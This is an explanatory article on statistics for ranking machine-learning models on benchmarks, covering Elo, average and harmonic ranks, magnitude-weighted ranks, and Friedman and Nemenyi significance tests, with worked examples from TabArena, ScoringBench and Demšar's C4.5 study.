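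In the TabArena launch results that Erickson and colleagues published, sorting all 44 entries by Elo gives the same order as sorting them by average rank. In the larger 2026 version of the benchmark, Tschalzev and colleagues found that Elo, average rank and win rate gave nearly identical orders. Leading on all three is therefore little more evidence of a model's quality than leading on one.

The win rate implied by an Elo gap can differ from the actual one. By the formula, A's lead of 169 points implies that it beats B 73% of the time, but it won 80%. A rating also has no fixed meaning outside its own benchmark. *Thinking in Depth* compares four versions of one neural network, with ratings of 1,115.6, 1,093.1, 969.0 and 822.3. These average exactly 1,000, so a rating above 1,000 means better than the average of the four, whereas on TabArena it means better than a default random forest. *Test-Time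 Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same 68 reference entries for all its Elo results, because a rating depends on which models are in the comparison.

Some benchmarks calculate Elo ratings as chess federations do, adjusting them after each contest. The final ratings then depend on the order of the contests and may not match the average rank exactly. This is presumably why *Thinking in Depth* averages the ratings on one of its benchmarks over 30 random orders of the datasets.

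### When results are missing

The average rank and the Bradley–Terry ratings are only certain to agree if every model has a result on every dataset. Suppose two more models, X and Y, each have results on ten other datasets. X's only opponent is A, which it beats four times. Y's only opponent is B, which it beats five times. Y has the higher win rate and the better average rank, 1.5 against 1.6. But X faced the stronger opponent, so the Bradley–Terry fit rates X higher. If B's rating is 1,000, A's is 1,241, X's is about 1,171 and Y's is 1,000.

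This adjustment accounts for the strength of the opponents but not for the choice of datasets. If X's developers left out the datasets on which it does badly, its rating will still be too high.

Most benchmarks therefore fill the gaps with substitute results, so the ranks partly reflect the substitute. For example, the tuned and ensembled version of TabPFNv2 had an average rank of 14.9 in TabArena's launch results, but that average uses the default random forest's results in place of TabPFNv2's on 18 datasets. The random forest's average rank was 33.1 overall. If it was about the same on those 18 datasets, TabPFNv2's average rank on the other 33 was about 5.

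Shchur and colleagues face a similar problem with forecasting models that were trained on some of the benchmark's data. They replace the affected results with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model that was not trained on any of the data. Dropping the affected tasks only for the model concerned would make its win rate incomparable with the others, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each such submission. As a check, they removed the ten affected tasks and one model that had been trained on too many other tasks, and the order of the remaining models did not change.

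### Giving more weight to the top ranks

Painsky objects that the average rank gives the same weight to the gap between first and fifth place as to the gap between 21st and 25th, although a model in 21st place is seldom much better than one in 25th. The harmonic mean rank gives more weight to the top:

$$H_j = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/r_{ij}}$$

A lower value is again better. A first place adds 1 to the sum in the denominator, a second place adds 0.5, and a 20th place adds only 0.05. Moving from fifth to first raises the sum by 0.8, while moving from 25th to 21st raises it by less than 0.01.

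In the example with three models, B is second on every dataset and has a clearly better average rank than C (2.0 against 2.6). Their harmonic mean ranks are closer (2.00 against 2.14) because the harmonic mean gives more weight to C's two first places. Counting only first places favors C even more, putting it ahead of B, since A has eight, C has two and B has none.

Erickson and colleagues added the harmonic mean rank to TabArena because a model that is sometimes very good and sometimes very bad is more likely to be useful alongside other models than one that is always mediocre. In their launch results, the tuned and ensembled version of RealMLP, a neural network, had the best average rank, 8.5, but was first on only one dataset. TabPFNv2 was first on 11 datasets and had the best harmonic mean rank, 3.1, despite the substituted results. TabDPT, another pretrained model, had a much worse average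 rank than RealMLP, 20.3, but it was first on seven datasets and its harmonic mean rank was slightly better, 4.8 compared with 4.9.

Tschalzev and colleagues added hypothetical models to TabArena's 27. A model that came sixth on every dataset would top the leaderboard by both Elo and average rank. A model could come first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, yet miss the top ten on four of the five main summaries, all except the harmonic mean rank. With 28 models, coming first on 60% of the datasets and last on the rest gives an average rank of 11.8.

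Tschalzev and colleagues conclude that the usual summaries are good for choosing a reliable default model but can hide models that are uniquely good on particular datasets. Counting first places is a crude remedy, partly because near-copies distort the count. If a benchmark includes two almost identical versions of its best model, they will split the first places, and each may look weaker than a model that rarely beats either of them.

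## When the two averages name different winners

In the ten-dataset example, model A has the better average rank (1.2 against 1.8), but model B has the lower average error (0.128 against 0.160). For two models, a short calculation shows exactly when the two averages favor different models.

### The condition for two models

Suppose A beats B on a share $p$ of the datasets and loses on the rest. Let $g$ be A's average margin on the datasets it wins, and $l$ its average margin of defeat on the others. A's average rank is $2 - p$ and B's is $1 + p$, so A has the better average rank whenever it wins more than half the datasets. The gap in average error is

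$$\bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_B = (1-p)\,l - p\,g$$

and B has the lower average error when this is positive. A therefore leads on average rank but trails on average error exactly when

$$p > \frac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{l}{g} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side of the last inequality is A's number of wins divided by its number of losses. If the models tie on some datasets, this ratio replaces $p/(1-p)$ in the condition, because a tie changes neither gap.

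In the example, A wins eight datasets and loses two, so the threshold is 4. A loses by 0.20 and wins by 0.01, so the ratio is 20, far above the threshold. B's error on the last two datasets could rise from 0.20 to 0.36 before A matched B's average error.

Of two models, the one that wins more datasets has the better average rank, but it has the worse average error if its average losing margin is large enough relative to its average winning margin. That ratio must exceed 1.5 for a model that wins 60% of the datasets, 3 for one that wins 75%, and 9 for one that wins 90%. The two averages can therefore favor different models when the models are closely matched and one's losses are only slightly larger than its wins. A model that wins nearly every dataset has the worse average error only if it loses badly somewhere.

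In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) use a case of the second kind to argue against average ranks. They imagine a method with a 90% chance of a trivial loss to its rival and a 10% chance of a major gain. They write that many people would choose that method, but the average rank strongly favours the rival. By the condition above, average error favours the method only if the typical gain is more than nine times the typical loss.

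The condition also applies to other averages, provided they keep the order of the two models on each dataset. Only the margins change. For the ten-dataset example they are:

| What one averages | A's margin when it wins | A's margin when it loses | Ratio | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Improvability | 9.1 points | 50 points | 5.5 | B |
| Logarithm of the error | 0.095 | 0.693 | 7.3 | B |
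| Error | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | B |
| Squared error | 0.0021 | 0.12 | 57 | B |

The threshold is 4 in every row. With two models the ratio for ranks is always 1, so the average rank depends only on the number of wins. Taking logarithms, as the geometric mean does, shrinks large margins relative to small ones, while squaring enlarges them. Switching from absolute to squared errors is therefore likely to increase disagreement with the average rank.

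For each pair of leading models on a leaderboard, Oh counted how many datasets the model with the better mean score won. TSFM-Bench, a forecasting benchmark, scores the same models on the same datasets by both absolute and squared error. Among its 14 models and 72 datasets, the model with the better mean absolute error won 64% of the datasets on average. With squared error, the figure was 54%, barely more than half.

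### More than two models

With only two models, the loser on a dataset always ranks one place below the winner. In a larger pool the gap can be wider, because other models may finish between them. Suppose A finishes on average $g_r$ places ahead of B on the datasets where it wins and $l_r$ places behind on those where it loses. By the same reasoning as before, A has the better average rank when $l_r/g_r < p/(1-p)$. The two averages disagree about A and B when $p/(1-p)$ lies between $l_r/g_r$ and $l/g$.

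Adding four models to the ten-dataset example, each with an error of 0.30 on every dataset, changes which model has the best average rank. The new models all finish behind A and B on the first eight datasets. On the last two they finish between B (0.20) and A (0.40), which pushes A from second place to sixth. A's average rank becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.8, so B leads on both averages.

A large failure can therefore worsen a model's average rank more than a small one, if enough other models have errors between the two. This is probably one reason the two averages often agree on large leaderboards. But rank is a crude measure of the size of a failure, since the number of models in between depends on which ones the benchmark includes.

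A comparison of five time-series classifiers shows how other models can make the two averages disagree. These classifiers label sequences of measurements, for example as normal or abnormal heartbeats. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared the five on 108 of the 128 datasets in the public UCR archive. They published each classifier's mean accuracy and the wins, ties and losses for every pair.

The average ranks follow from those counts. MultiROCKET, for example, lost 129 of its comparisons with the other four classifiers and tied 37. If each tie counts as half a loss, it has 147.5 losses over 108 datasets, or 1.37 per dataset. Adding 1 gives its average rank of 2.37.

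| | Mean accuracy | Place by accuracy | Average rank | Place by average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET | 0.8643 | 1 | 2.37 | 1 |
| ROCKET | 0.8524 | 2 | 2.88 | 3 |
| H-InceptionTime | 0.8516 | 3 | 2.86 | 2 |
| InceptionTime | 0.8484 | 4 | 3.09 | 4 |
| ResNet | 0.8200 | 5 | 3.81 | 5 |

MultiROCKET is first on both averages, but ROCKET and H-InceptionTime swap places. The condition for two models cannot explain the swap, because ROCKET also beats H-InceptionTime head to head, with 51 wins, eight ties and 49 losses. H-InceptionTime has the better average rank because it does slightly better against the other models. Counting ties as half a win, it has 75 wins over ResNet to ROCKET's 72.5, and 42 over MultiROCKET to ROCKET's 40. Both have 61.5 over InceptionTime.

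In total, H-InceptionTime has 231.5 wins out of 432 and ROCKET has 229. If ResNet had not been in the comparison, their average ranks would have been equal. ROCKET's lead in accuracy adds up to only about 0.09 over all 108 datasets, so the lead would have reversed if ROCKET had scored ten percentage points lower on one dataset. A significance test on the pair gives a p-value of 0.75, so neither order is good evidence that one of these classifiers is better.

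### How far the summaries agree in practice

The two orders agree most closely in *ScoringBench*, which ranked 51 models on 101 datasets by average rank and again by average z-score, for each of 44 measures. The correlation between the two orders was about 0.97 on average.

One family of measures in these results, the energy scores, has a setting that controls how heavily large misses count. The correlation is 0.992 at a setting of 0.5 and 0.946 at 1.9, which is close to the value of 2 at which the score becomes a squared error. One would expect this drop from the condition for two models, though even 0.946 is high.

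There are two reasons not to read too much into these correlations. First, the models range from recent pretrained ones, many of them fine-tuned versions of a single model, to much weaker baselines, and almost any sensible summary will separate those. Second, z-scores already limit the effect of a very large error, since with 51 models no z-score can exceed about 7. Average ranks would probably agree less well with averages of the raw errors.

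A very small difference in average rank can decide the order at the top of a leaderboard. On ScoringBench's leaderboard for one measure of predicted distributions, ExaOneTabular has an average rank of 8.72 and TabPFNv3 has 8.73. Over 101 datasets, that gap equals one place on one dataset. But TabPFNv3 has the lower median error, 0.373 against 0.378.

Tschalzev and colleagues compared the summaries on TabArena's leaderboard, using results for 27 models on 51 datasets. To focus on strong models, they calculated correlations between the summaries only across models in the top ten on at least one of four summaries. The normalised score, harmonic mean rank and improvability largely agreed with Elo, average rank and win rate. They conclude that the usual summaries mostly measure the same thing.

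The agreement is most informative for improvability and the normalised score, which depend on the size of the errors. But both rescale each dataset by the pool's results and limit how much a bad failure can count. None of the summaries is a plain average of errors, so the comparison does not show how often the average rank would give a different result from such an average.

In Oh's figures for ten leaderboards, the model with the better mean score won 60% of the datasets or fewer in 21% to 60% of pairs, depending on the leaderboard. These shares are upper limits on how often the two averages disagree about a pair ranked on its own, since a model that wins 55% of the datasets still has the better average rank of the two. On TabArena, the share was 38% for the two-class datasets, 42% for the multiclass ones and 47% for the numerical ones.

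The result for numerical datasets seems to come mainly from their different units. For each pair of models, Oh also divided the mean gap by the standard deviation of the gaps across datasets. For the 13 numerical datasets, this ratio averaged 0.28 and hardly varied from pair to pair. If the two models differed on only one dataset and tied on the other 12, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{13}$, which is also 0.28. So the average RMSE probably reflects little more than the dataset with the largest numbers, and its disagreements with the average rank are no reason to doubt the rank.

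A disagreement between the two averages is more meaningful when all the tasks share a unit. Gordienko and colleagues note that HELM moved from mean win rate to mean score in 2025. Oh compared pairs of models on HELM's version of MMLU, which scores 57 subjects by the share of correct answers. The model with the better mean score won 70% of the subjects on average, but in 34% of the pairs it won 60% or fewer. The switch therefore probably left most pairs of leading models in the same order, but it could have reordered a substantial minority.

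Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, compared the choice of summary with other choices that benchmark authors make. They reanalysed the results of an existing study that tested 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients on 18 datasets. They used nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways to fill in missing results and four summaries: the mean, the median, the average rank and the number of first places. The combinations gave 288 leaderboards.

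Eight of the 13 methods came first on at least one leaderboard, and four more came second. The remaining one, a reference method that ignores all information about the patient, reached third place. Ten methods also came last or tied for last at least once.

The choice of summary usually mattered less than the choice of measure or datasets. It made little difference with one measure, which depends only on whether a method orders patients correctly by risk. But the largest change Nießl and colleagues found from altering a single option came from replacing the mean with the median.

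They also changed one option at a time to favour a particular method, as an author with a favourite might. Eleven of the 13 methods needed at most two changes to reach the highest place this procedure could give them, and eight reached their best place across all 288 leaderboards.

Nießl and colleagues caution that these results may not generalise. Many of the differences between the methods were small, and performance varied widely across datasets. Most of the selections contained only eight to ten datasets, which makes any order less stable. The study is good evidence that the choice of summary can change the order of closely matched methods, but weak evidence that it often reverses clear differences.

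### Steady models and specialists

The last section described two hypothetical models that Tschalzev and colleagues added to TabArena. The steady one came sixth on every dataset and still had the best average rank, so no real model had an average rank better than 6. The specialist, which came either first or last on each dataset, did badly on most summaries even when it won more than half the datasets.

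This happens because the specialist drops so many places when it fails. In a pool of 28 models, it finishes five places ahead of a sixth-place model when it comes first and 22 places behind when it comes last. To have the better average rank, it needs more than 4.4 first places for every last place, so it must come first on at least 42 of the 51 datasets. If only these two models were compared, 26 wins would be enough.

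The specialist's place by average error depends on how far behind it is on the datasets where it comes last, which ranks alone don't show. If all 28 models are within 1% of each other on those datasets, the last places barely hurt its average error. If it fails completely there, average error may put it even further down than average rank does.

Tschalzev and colleagues looked for models that no other model could replace, which the usual summaries don't show. On each dataset, they tested whether the best model was significantly better than each of the others over the repeated train-test splits. They called the models that were not significantly worse than the best "sufficient" for that dataset. If all the others were significantly worse, they called the best model "irreplaceable". They called a model "fallible" on a dataset when the median model was significantly better than it.

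Of these three counts, fallibility correlated most strongly with the standard summaries and irreplaceability most weakly. So a good place on the leaderboard is mostly a sign that a model avoids bad results.

RealMLP, which had the best average rank in TabArena's launch results, is a real example of a steady model. In the 2026 analysis, it had the second-best record for avoiding failures, but it was sufficient, meaning it matched the best model, on only two of the 51 datasets. That count placed it 13th, and it was irreplaceable on no dataset. The count was low partly because stronger models had joined the benchmark since launch, but even at launch RealMLP was first on only one dataset.

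CatBoost, TabDPT and ModernNCA were each irreplaceable on at least one dataset but failed on many others. Models with similar places on the leaderboard can also have different strengths. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 had similar results on the standard summaries, yet each was irreplaceable on several datasets.

A steady model like RealMLP is a reasonable choice for someone who can run only one model and can't test it first. Someone who can try several models on their own data and keep the best would do better to include a specialist, because if it fails they lose only the time spent testing it. Tschalzev and colleagues recommend starting with a robust default and then trying models that are irreplaceable on other datasets.

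### Weighting ranks by their margins

Rajabinasab and colleagues try to combine the two kinds of average in one number. Their method, Magnitude-Aware Rank Statistics (MARS), multiplies each rank by a weight that grows as a model's score approaches the worst score on the dataset. Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of model $j$ on dataset $i$, with higher scores better, and let $y_i^{\max}$ and $y_i^{\min}$ be the best and worst scores there. The weight is

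$$v_{ij} = \frac{y_i^{\max} - y_i^{\min}}{y_{ij} - y_i^{\min}}$$

and the MARS score is the average of rank times weight, with lower values better:

$$M_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ij}\,v_{ij}$$

The best model on a dataset has a weight of 1, and a model halfway between the best and the worst has a weight of 2. The formula would divide by zero for the worst model, so that model instead gets the largest weight among the other models plus the largest jump between neighbouring weights, or plus 1 if there is no jump.

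One of the six invented scenarios in the paper is the example with 40 datasets from the first section:

| | Accuracy on 30 datasets | Rank × weight | Accuracy on 10 datasets | Rank × weight | MARS score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 87 | 22.5 | 1.25 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 2.03 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| Method C | 0.20 | 3.10 | 0.08 | 258 | 66.8 | 3.00 |

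B is far ahead of A on MARS but behind A by average rank. Rajabinasab and colleagues regard B as the right winner because A's many wins are tiny and its failures are huge.

However, the size of A's penalty depends more on C than on B. On the last ten datasets, A's weight is 0.87 / 0.02 = 43.5, because A is only 0.02 ahead of C. If C had scored 0 there instead of 0.08, A's weight would have been 9.5 and its MARS score 5.5. With only two models, MARS ignores the margins it was designed to take into account, and the winner of a dataset always gets 1 and the loser 2 × 2 = 4. Without C, A would therefore win, with a MARS score of 1.75 to B's 3.25.

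The same problem appears in the ten-dataset example. With a third model whose error is 0.50 on every dataset, B has the better MARS score, 1.84 against 2.00. If the third model's error is 0.90 instead, A has the better score, 1.36 against 1.82. The third model is last on all ten datasets in both cases, so the average ranks of A and B stay at 1.2 and 1.8, and their average errors do not change either. Under min-max scaling, too, a third model can change which of two models has the better score.

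MARS also doesn't limit how much one dataset can count. Rajabinasab and colleagues describe it as inherently robust to a very small number of anomalous results. But suppose A failed on just one of the 40 datasets in their scenario and narrowly won the other 39. Its MARS score would be 3.15 and B's 2.01, so a single failure would still put A behind.

In the most realistic of the six scenarios, with eight methods and random noise, MARS and the average rank put the methods in a similar order. The paper includes no real benchmark, so it is unclear how often the weights would change a published result, or whether they would improve it.

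Publishing two summaries avoids these problems. The ScoringBench paper recommends reporting one based on ranks and one that reflects the size of the differences. Shchur and colleagues do this for fev-bench with the win rate and the skill score. If the two summaries order a pair of models differently, comparing each model's number of wins and average winning margin will show why.

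## Testing whether the top average rank could be chance

Some model always has the best average rank, even when all the models are equally good. Suppose we test ten equally good models on 20 datasets. On each dataset, every model is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 10, so each has an expected average rank of 5.5. The actual averages will scatter around 5.5, and chance will determine which model has the best one.

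To see how good luck alone can make the leader look, start with the gap between two models. For $k$ equal models, the difference between two models' ranks on one dataset has a variance of $k(k+1)/6$, or 18.3 for ten models. Averaging over $N$ independent datasets divides the variance by $N$, so the standard deviation of the gap between two average ranks is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} = \sqrt{\frac{10 \times 11}{6 \times 20}} \approx 0.957$$

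The gap between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw, so the ten average ranks behave roughly like ten draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $0.957/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.677$. They are not quite independent, because they must add up to 55, but this only fixes their mean at 5.5 and does not change the gaps between them.

In ten normal draws, the lowest is on average 1.539 standard deviations below the centre, and the second lowest is 1.001 below it. This gives the expected average ranks of the two leading models:

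$$5.5 - 1.539 \times 0.677 \approx 4.46, \qquad 5.5 - 1.001 \times 0.677 \approx 4.82$$

With ten identical models and 20 datasets, we should expect the leader to have an average rank of about 4.5, about 0.36 ahead of the runner-up, and the last-placed model to average about 6.5. These gaps shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of datasets, so with 80 datasets the expected lead is still about 0.18.

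### The Friedman test

The economist Milton Friedman published a test in 1937 for whether average ranks differ by more than this kind of luck would explain. Its null hypothesis is that on every dataset all possible orders of the models are equally likely. The test statistic adds up the squared distances between the average ranks and their expected value:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

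If the null hypothesis is true, this statistic averages $k-1$. Its largest possible value is $N(k-1)$, which occurs when the models rank in the same order on every dataset. With enough data, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis, so it can be compared with published cut-offs. As a rule of thumb, Demšar suggests using this approximation with more than ten datasets and more than five models, and refers readers with less data to tables of exact values.

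Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that the chi-squared version is too conservative, meaning that it misses too many real differences. They proposed a different statistic:

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1) - \chi^2_F}$$

The cut-offs for $F_F$ come from the F distribution with $k-1$ and $(k-1)(N-1)$ degrees of freedom. Its denominator is the maximum possible value of $\chi^2_F$ minus the observed value, so $F_F$ grows very large as the datasets approach perfect agreement on the ranking. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (2026) compares seven models on only five household appliances, so it reports both statistics for its main comparison.

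In the ten-dataset example, models A and B have average ranks of 1.2 and 1.8, so

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12 \times 10}{2 \times 3}\left[(1.2-1.5)^2 + (1.8-1.5)^2\right] = 3.6, \qquad F_F = \frac{9 \times 3.6}{10 - 3.6} \approx 5.06$$

The 0.05 cut-offs are 3.84 and 5.12. A's eight wins out of ten fall just short on both.

Repeated-measures analysis of variance, or ANOVA, is a more familiar test for comparing several models, and it uses the errors themselves instead of ranks. Demšar advises against it for benchmarks because it assumes normally distributed results and equal variances, and there is no reason to expect either. The Friedman test, which uses ranks, seems to detect differences about as well. In 1940 Friedman ran both tests on 56 problems, and at the 0.05 level they agreed on 50. Of the other six, ANOVA alone found a significant difference in two and the Friedman test alone in four.

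### The Nemenyi test

A significant Friedman result means only that some models probably differ. To find out which ones, benchmark authors usually turn to the Nemenyi test, which compares every pair of average ranks with the same critical difference:

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The square root is $s$, the standard deviation of the gap between two equal models. The multiplier $q$ accounts for the number of pairs. It comes from the distribution of the gap between the largest and smallest of $k$ normal draws, and is set so that when all the models are equal, the gap between the best and the worst exceeds the critical difference only about 5% of the time. At this 0.05 level, $q$ is 1.960 for two models and 3.164 for ten, because ten models form 45 pairs and a large gap is more likely to occur by chance in at least one of them.

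For ten models on 20 datasets, the critical difference is 3.164 × 0.957 ≈ 3.03, so a model with an average rank of 4.5 would be significantly better only than models with an average rank above about 7.5. In the ten-dataset example, the critical difference is $1.960\sqrt{6/60} \approx 0.62$, so the gap of 0.60 between A and B is not significant by this test either.

### Demšar's decision trees

Demšar's worked example compares four versions of the decision-tree program C4.5 by their AUROCs on 14 datasets. Two of the program's settings affect the size of the tree. The first, $m$, is the smallest number of examples allowed in a leaf, and the second, $cf$, controls how heavily the program prunes the tree. One version is untuned, with $m$ fixed at 0 and $cf$ at 0.25, and the other three have $m$, $cf$ or both tuned.

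| Version of C4.5 | Sum of ranks | Average rank | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tuned | 27.5 | 1.964 | – |
| $m$ tuned | 28 | 2.000 | 0.036 |
| $cf$ tuned | 40.5 | 2.893 | 0.929 |
| Untuned | 44 | 3.143 | 1.179 |

If the four versions were equal, each would have an expected average rank of 2.5. The Friedman statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12 \times 14}{4 \times 5}\left[0.643^2 + 0.500^2 + 0.393^2 + 0.536^2\right] \approx 9.28$$

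and the Iman–Davenport version is

$$F_F = \frac{13 \times 9.28}{14 \times 3 - 9.28} \approx 3.69$$

With 3 and 39 degrees of freedom, the cut-off is 2.85, so the test rejects the hypothesis that all four versions perform equally well.

For four models $q$ is 2.569, so the critical difference is

$$CD = 2.569\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 5}{6 \times 14}} \approx 1.25$$

The largest gap in the table, between the best and worst versions, is 1.179, which is too small for the Nemenyi test to separate any pair. The overall test shows that the versions differ, but this follow-up test can't identify which ones.

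This is possible because the Nemenyi test compares one pair at a time, while the Friedman test combines the evidence from all four versions. The two versions with $m$ tuned have an average rank of 1.98, compared with 3.02 for the other two. The difference between these two groups accounts for 9.01 of the Friedman statistic of 9.28. That 9.01 alone exceeds 7.81, the chi-squared cut-off for the whole statistic, so there is fairly good evidence that tuning $m$ helps, even though no single pair of versions shows it.

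Demšar concludes more cautiously that when the two tests disagree like this, we can say only that some of the models differ. Demšar also found such disagreements in only a few of about 1,000 experiments on real datasets.

### Comparing one model with the rest

Researchers who propose a new model often want to know only whether it beats the existing ones. They can then compare just that model, called the control, with each of the others. With $k$ models this takes $k-1$ comparisons instead of $k(k-1)/2$, so the correction for multiple comparisons can be milder. The Bonferroni–Dunn test uses the same formula for the critical difference but takes $q$ from the normal distribution, after dividing the 0.05 cut-off by $k-1$.

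| Number of models | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$, every pair (Nemenyi) | 1.960 | 2.569 | 2.728 | 2.949 | 3.164 |
| $q$, one control (Bonferroni–Dunn) | 1.960 | 2.394 | 2.498 | 2.638 | 2.773 |

If the question about C4.5 had been whether tuning helps, each tuned version would be compared only with the untuned version as the control, and the critical difference would fall from 1.25 to 1.17. The version with both settings tuned is now significantly better than the control, with a gap of 1.179. The version with only $m$ tuned has a gap of 1.143, just too small to be significant, and tuning $cf$ alone makes no detectable difference. Holm's procedure, a less strict correction, finds both versions with $m$ tuned significantly better than the control.

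Researchers have to choose the control before seeing the results. If they instead pick the model with the best average rank and test whether it beats the others, the largest gap they test is the one between the best and worst models. If all the models are equal, the Nemenyi value of $q$ keeps this gap below the cut-off 95% of the time. For ten models, Demšar gives a Nemenyi value of 2.920 at the 0.10 level. The Bonferroni–Dunn value of 2.773 is lower, so anyone who used it to test the top-ranked model would find a false difference more than 10% of the time.

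### How to read a critical difference diagram

Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, a compact way to show the results of these tests. It places the models along a line by average rank, and a short bar above the line shows the length of the critical difference. Thick horizontal bars join groups of models whose average ranks are all within one critical difference of each other, so two models differ significantly if no bar joins them.

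At the 0.05 level, a single bar would join all four versions of C4.5. Demšar draws the diagram at the 0.10 level instead, where the critical difference is 1.12. One bar joins the untuned version and the one with $cf$ tuned, and another joins the version with $cf$ tuned and the two with $m$ tuned. The untuned version is therefore significantly worse than the two with $m$ tuned, but the version with $cf$ tuned is not significantly different from any of the others.

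For comparisons with a control, the diagram instead marks an interval of one critical difference on either side of the control. Models outside this interval differ significantly from the control.

Demšar's diagrams put the best model on the right, while those in *PoolBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to condense a language model's internal activity into a representation of a concept, put it on the left. The bars can also come from a different test, such as the Wilcoxon tests on pairs of models that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues used in their diagrams of time-series classifiers. The distance between two models on the line then does not show whether they differ significantly, because they can be close together without a bar or far apart with one.

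### How many datasets a significant lead takes

The critical difference shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets. For ten models it is 3.03 with 20 datasets and 1.92 with 50, and halving it always takes four times as many datasets. Solving the formula for $N$ gives the number of datasets at which a gap of $D$ places becomes significant:

$$N = \frac{q^2\,k(k+1)}{6D^2}$$

| Gap in average rank | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models |
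|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 38 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 149 | 735 |
| 0.25 | 62 | 596 | 2,937 |

Few benchmarks have 184 datasets, let alone 735, so with ten models a lead of half a place is almost never significant by this test.

The table makes the effect of the number of models look larger than it is, because half a place means less in a larger pool. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to win rates of 75% and 25% with two models, but to a difference of less than six percentage points with ten. If we fix the difference in win rate at ten points, the test needs 385 datasets for two models, 233 for five and 227 for ten, so detecting a small difference takes hundreds of datasets however many models there are.

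These figures also assume that the gap in the results is exactly as large as the true gap. In practice it will be smaller about half the time, so 735 datasets give only about a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5 among ten models. For an 80% chance one would need roughly 1,180. With 20 datasets, a model that is truly one place better than a rival has about a 2% chance of a significant lead over it. (Both estimates use the same standard deviation as for equal models.)

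Some papers apply the test to very few datasets. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven methods on six datasets, which gives a critical difference of 3.68. The study of household appliances compares seven models on five appliances, which gives a critical difference of 4.03. With seven methods, the largest possible gap in average rank, between one that is always first and one that is always last, is only 6. The narrativity study still found a consistent difference between explanations from templates and explanations from language models. The test can therefore detect large differences, but it is little help in comparing methods of similar quality.

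Rajabinasab and colleagues also call the test conservative and say that it often misses real differences when there are few datasets.

### Published leaders

In the comparison of five time-series classifiers from the previous section, MultiROCKET had the best average rank, 2.37, on 108 datasets. The Friedman statistic is about 48, far above the cut-off of 9.49, so the classifiers clearly differ. The critical difference is

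$$CD = 2.728\sqrt{\frac{5 \times 6}{6 \times 108}} \approx 0.59$$

MultiROCKET's leads over H-InceptionTime (0.49) and ROCKET (0.51) are too small to be significant. Its leads over InceptionTime (0.72) and ResNet (1.44) are significant.

Even if MultiROCKET had been the control from the start, the critical difference would have been 0.54, which is still larger than both leads. A lead of 0.49 would be significant with 155 datasets, but the UCR archive has only 128. The Wilcoxon tests that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues used give a slightly different result, since their diagram joins MultiROCKET to H-InceptionTime but not to ROCKET.

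In larger pools, the leader may be indistinguishable from many other models. For the 51 models and 101 datasets in *ScoringBench*, $q$ is about 4.0 and the critical difference about 8.4. On the leaderboard where ExaOneTabular (8.72) is 0.01 places ahead of TabPFNv3, about 20 models are within 8.4 places of the top, so the test can't separate any of them from the leader. Most of these are fine-tuned versions of one model, so it is not surprising that they perform alike. The leading group as a whole is significantly better than baselines such as one version of XGBoost (39.0), a widely used method based on decision trees.

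TabArena's launch results cover 44 entries and 51 datasets, which gives a critical difference of about 10 places. The leader, RealMLP (average rank 8.5), is therefore also not significantly better than LightGBM (9.9), CatBoost (11.6) or even TabPFNv2 (14.9).

*PoolBench* found a similar pattern with only 11 concepts in place of datasets. The Nemenyi test can't separate its best-ranked strategies from each other, although they are significantly better than the weaker default strategies. *MDL-GBG* (2026), which proposes a clustering method, compares eight methods on 18 datasets, after dropping datasets on which several methods ran out of memory. The Friedman test rejects equality on all three measures, with p-values below 0.0002. But the critical difference is 2.47, and the proposed method is not significantly different from three of its seven rivals on any measure.

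All of these calculations assume that the datasets are independent. Berta and colleagues use the Friedman and Nemenyi tests in CalArena. One of its benchmarks has 832 experiments, from eight classifiers on each of 104 datasets, and the diagram averages the ranks over all 832. With 20 methods, the critical difference is 1.03 for 832 independent results and 2.91 for 104. The larger value seems safer, since results from the same dataset are likely to be correlated. Berta and colleagues do account for this correlation in their win-rate intervals on that benchmark, by resampling whole datasets.

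### Exact p-values

The critical difference relies on average ranks being roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when there are few datasets. Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues show how to avoid this approximation in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* (2017). If the $k$ models are equal, there are $k!$ equally likely orders on each dataset and $(k!)^N$ combinations across $N$ datasets. For four models and 14 datasets, that is about $2 \times 10^{19}$. Their formula counts how many of these combinations give a particular difference between two models' rank sums, without listing them. For 100 models and 100 datasets, the calculation took about half a second on a desktop computer.

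In the ten-dataset example, the rank sums are 12 and 18. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.058, just short of significance, but the exact value is 0.109, the chance of getting at least eight heads or at least eight tails in ten tosses of a fair coin. The approximation also makes the first entry in the table of required datasets too low. It gives four datasets for two models when one wins every time, but the exact p-value for four wins out of four is 0.125.

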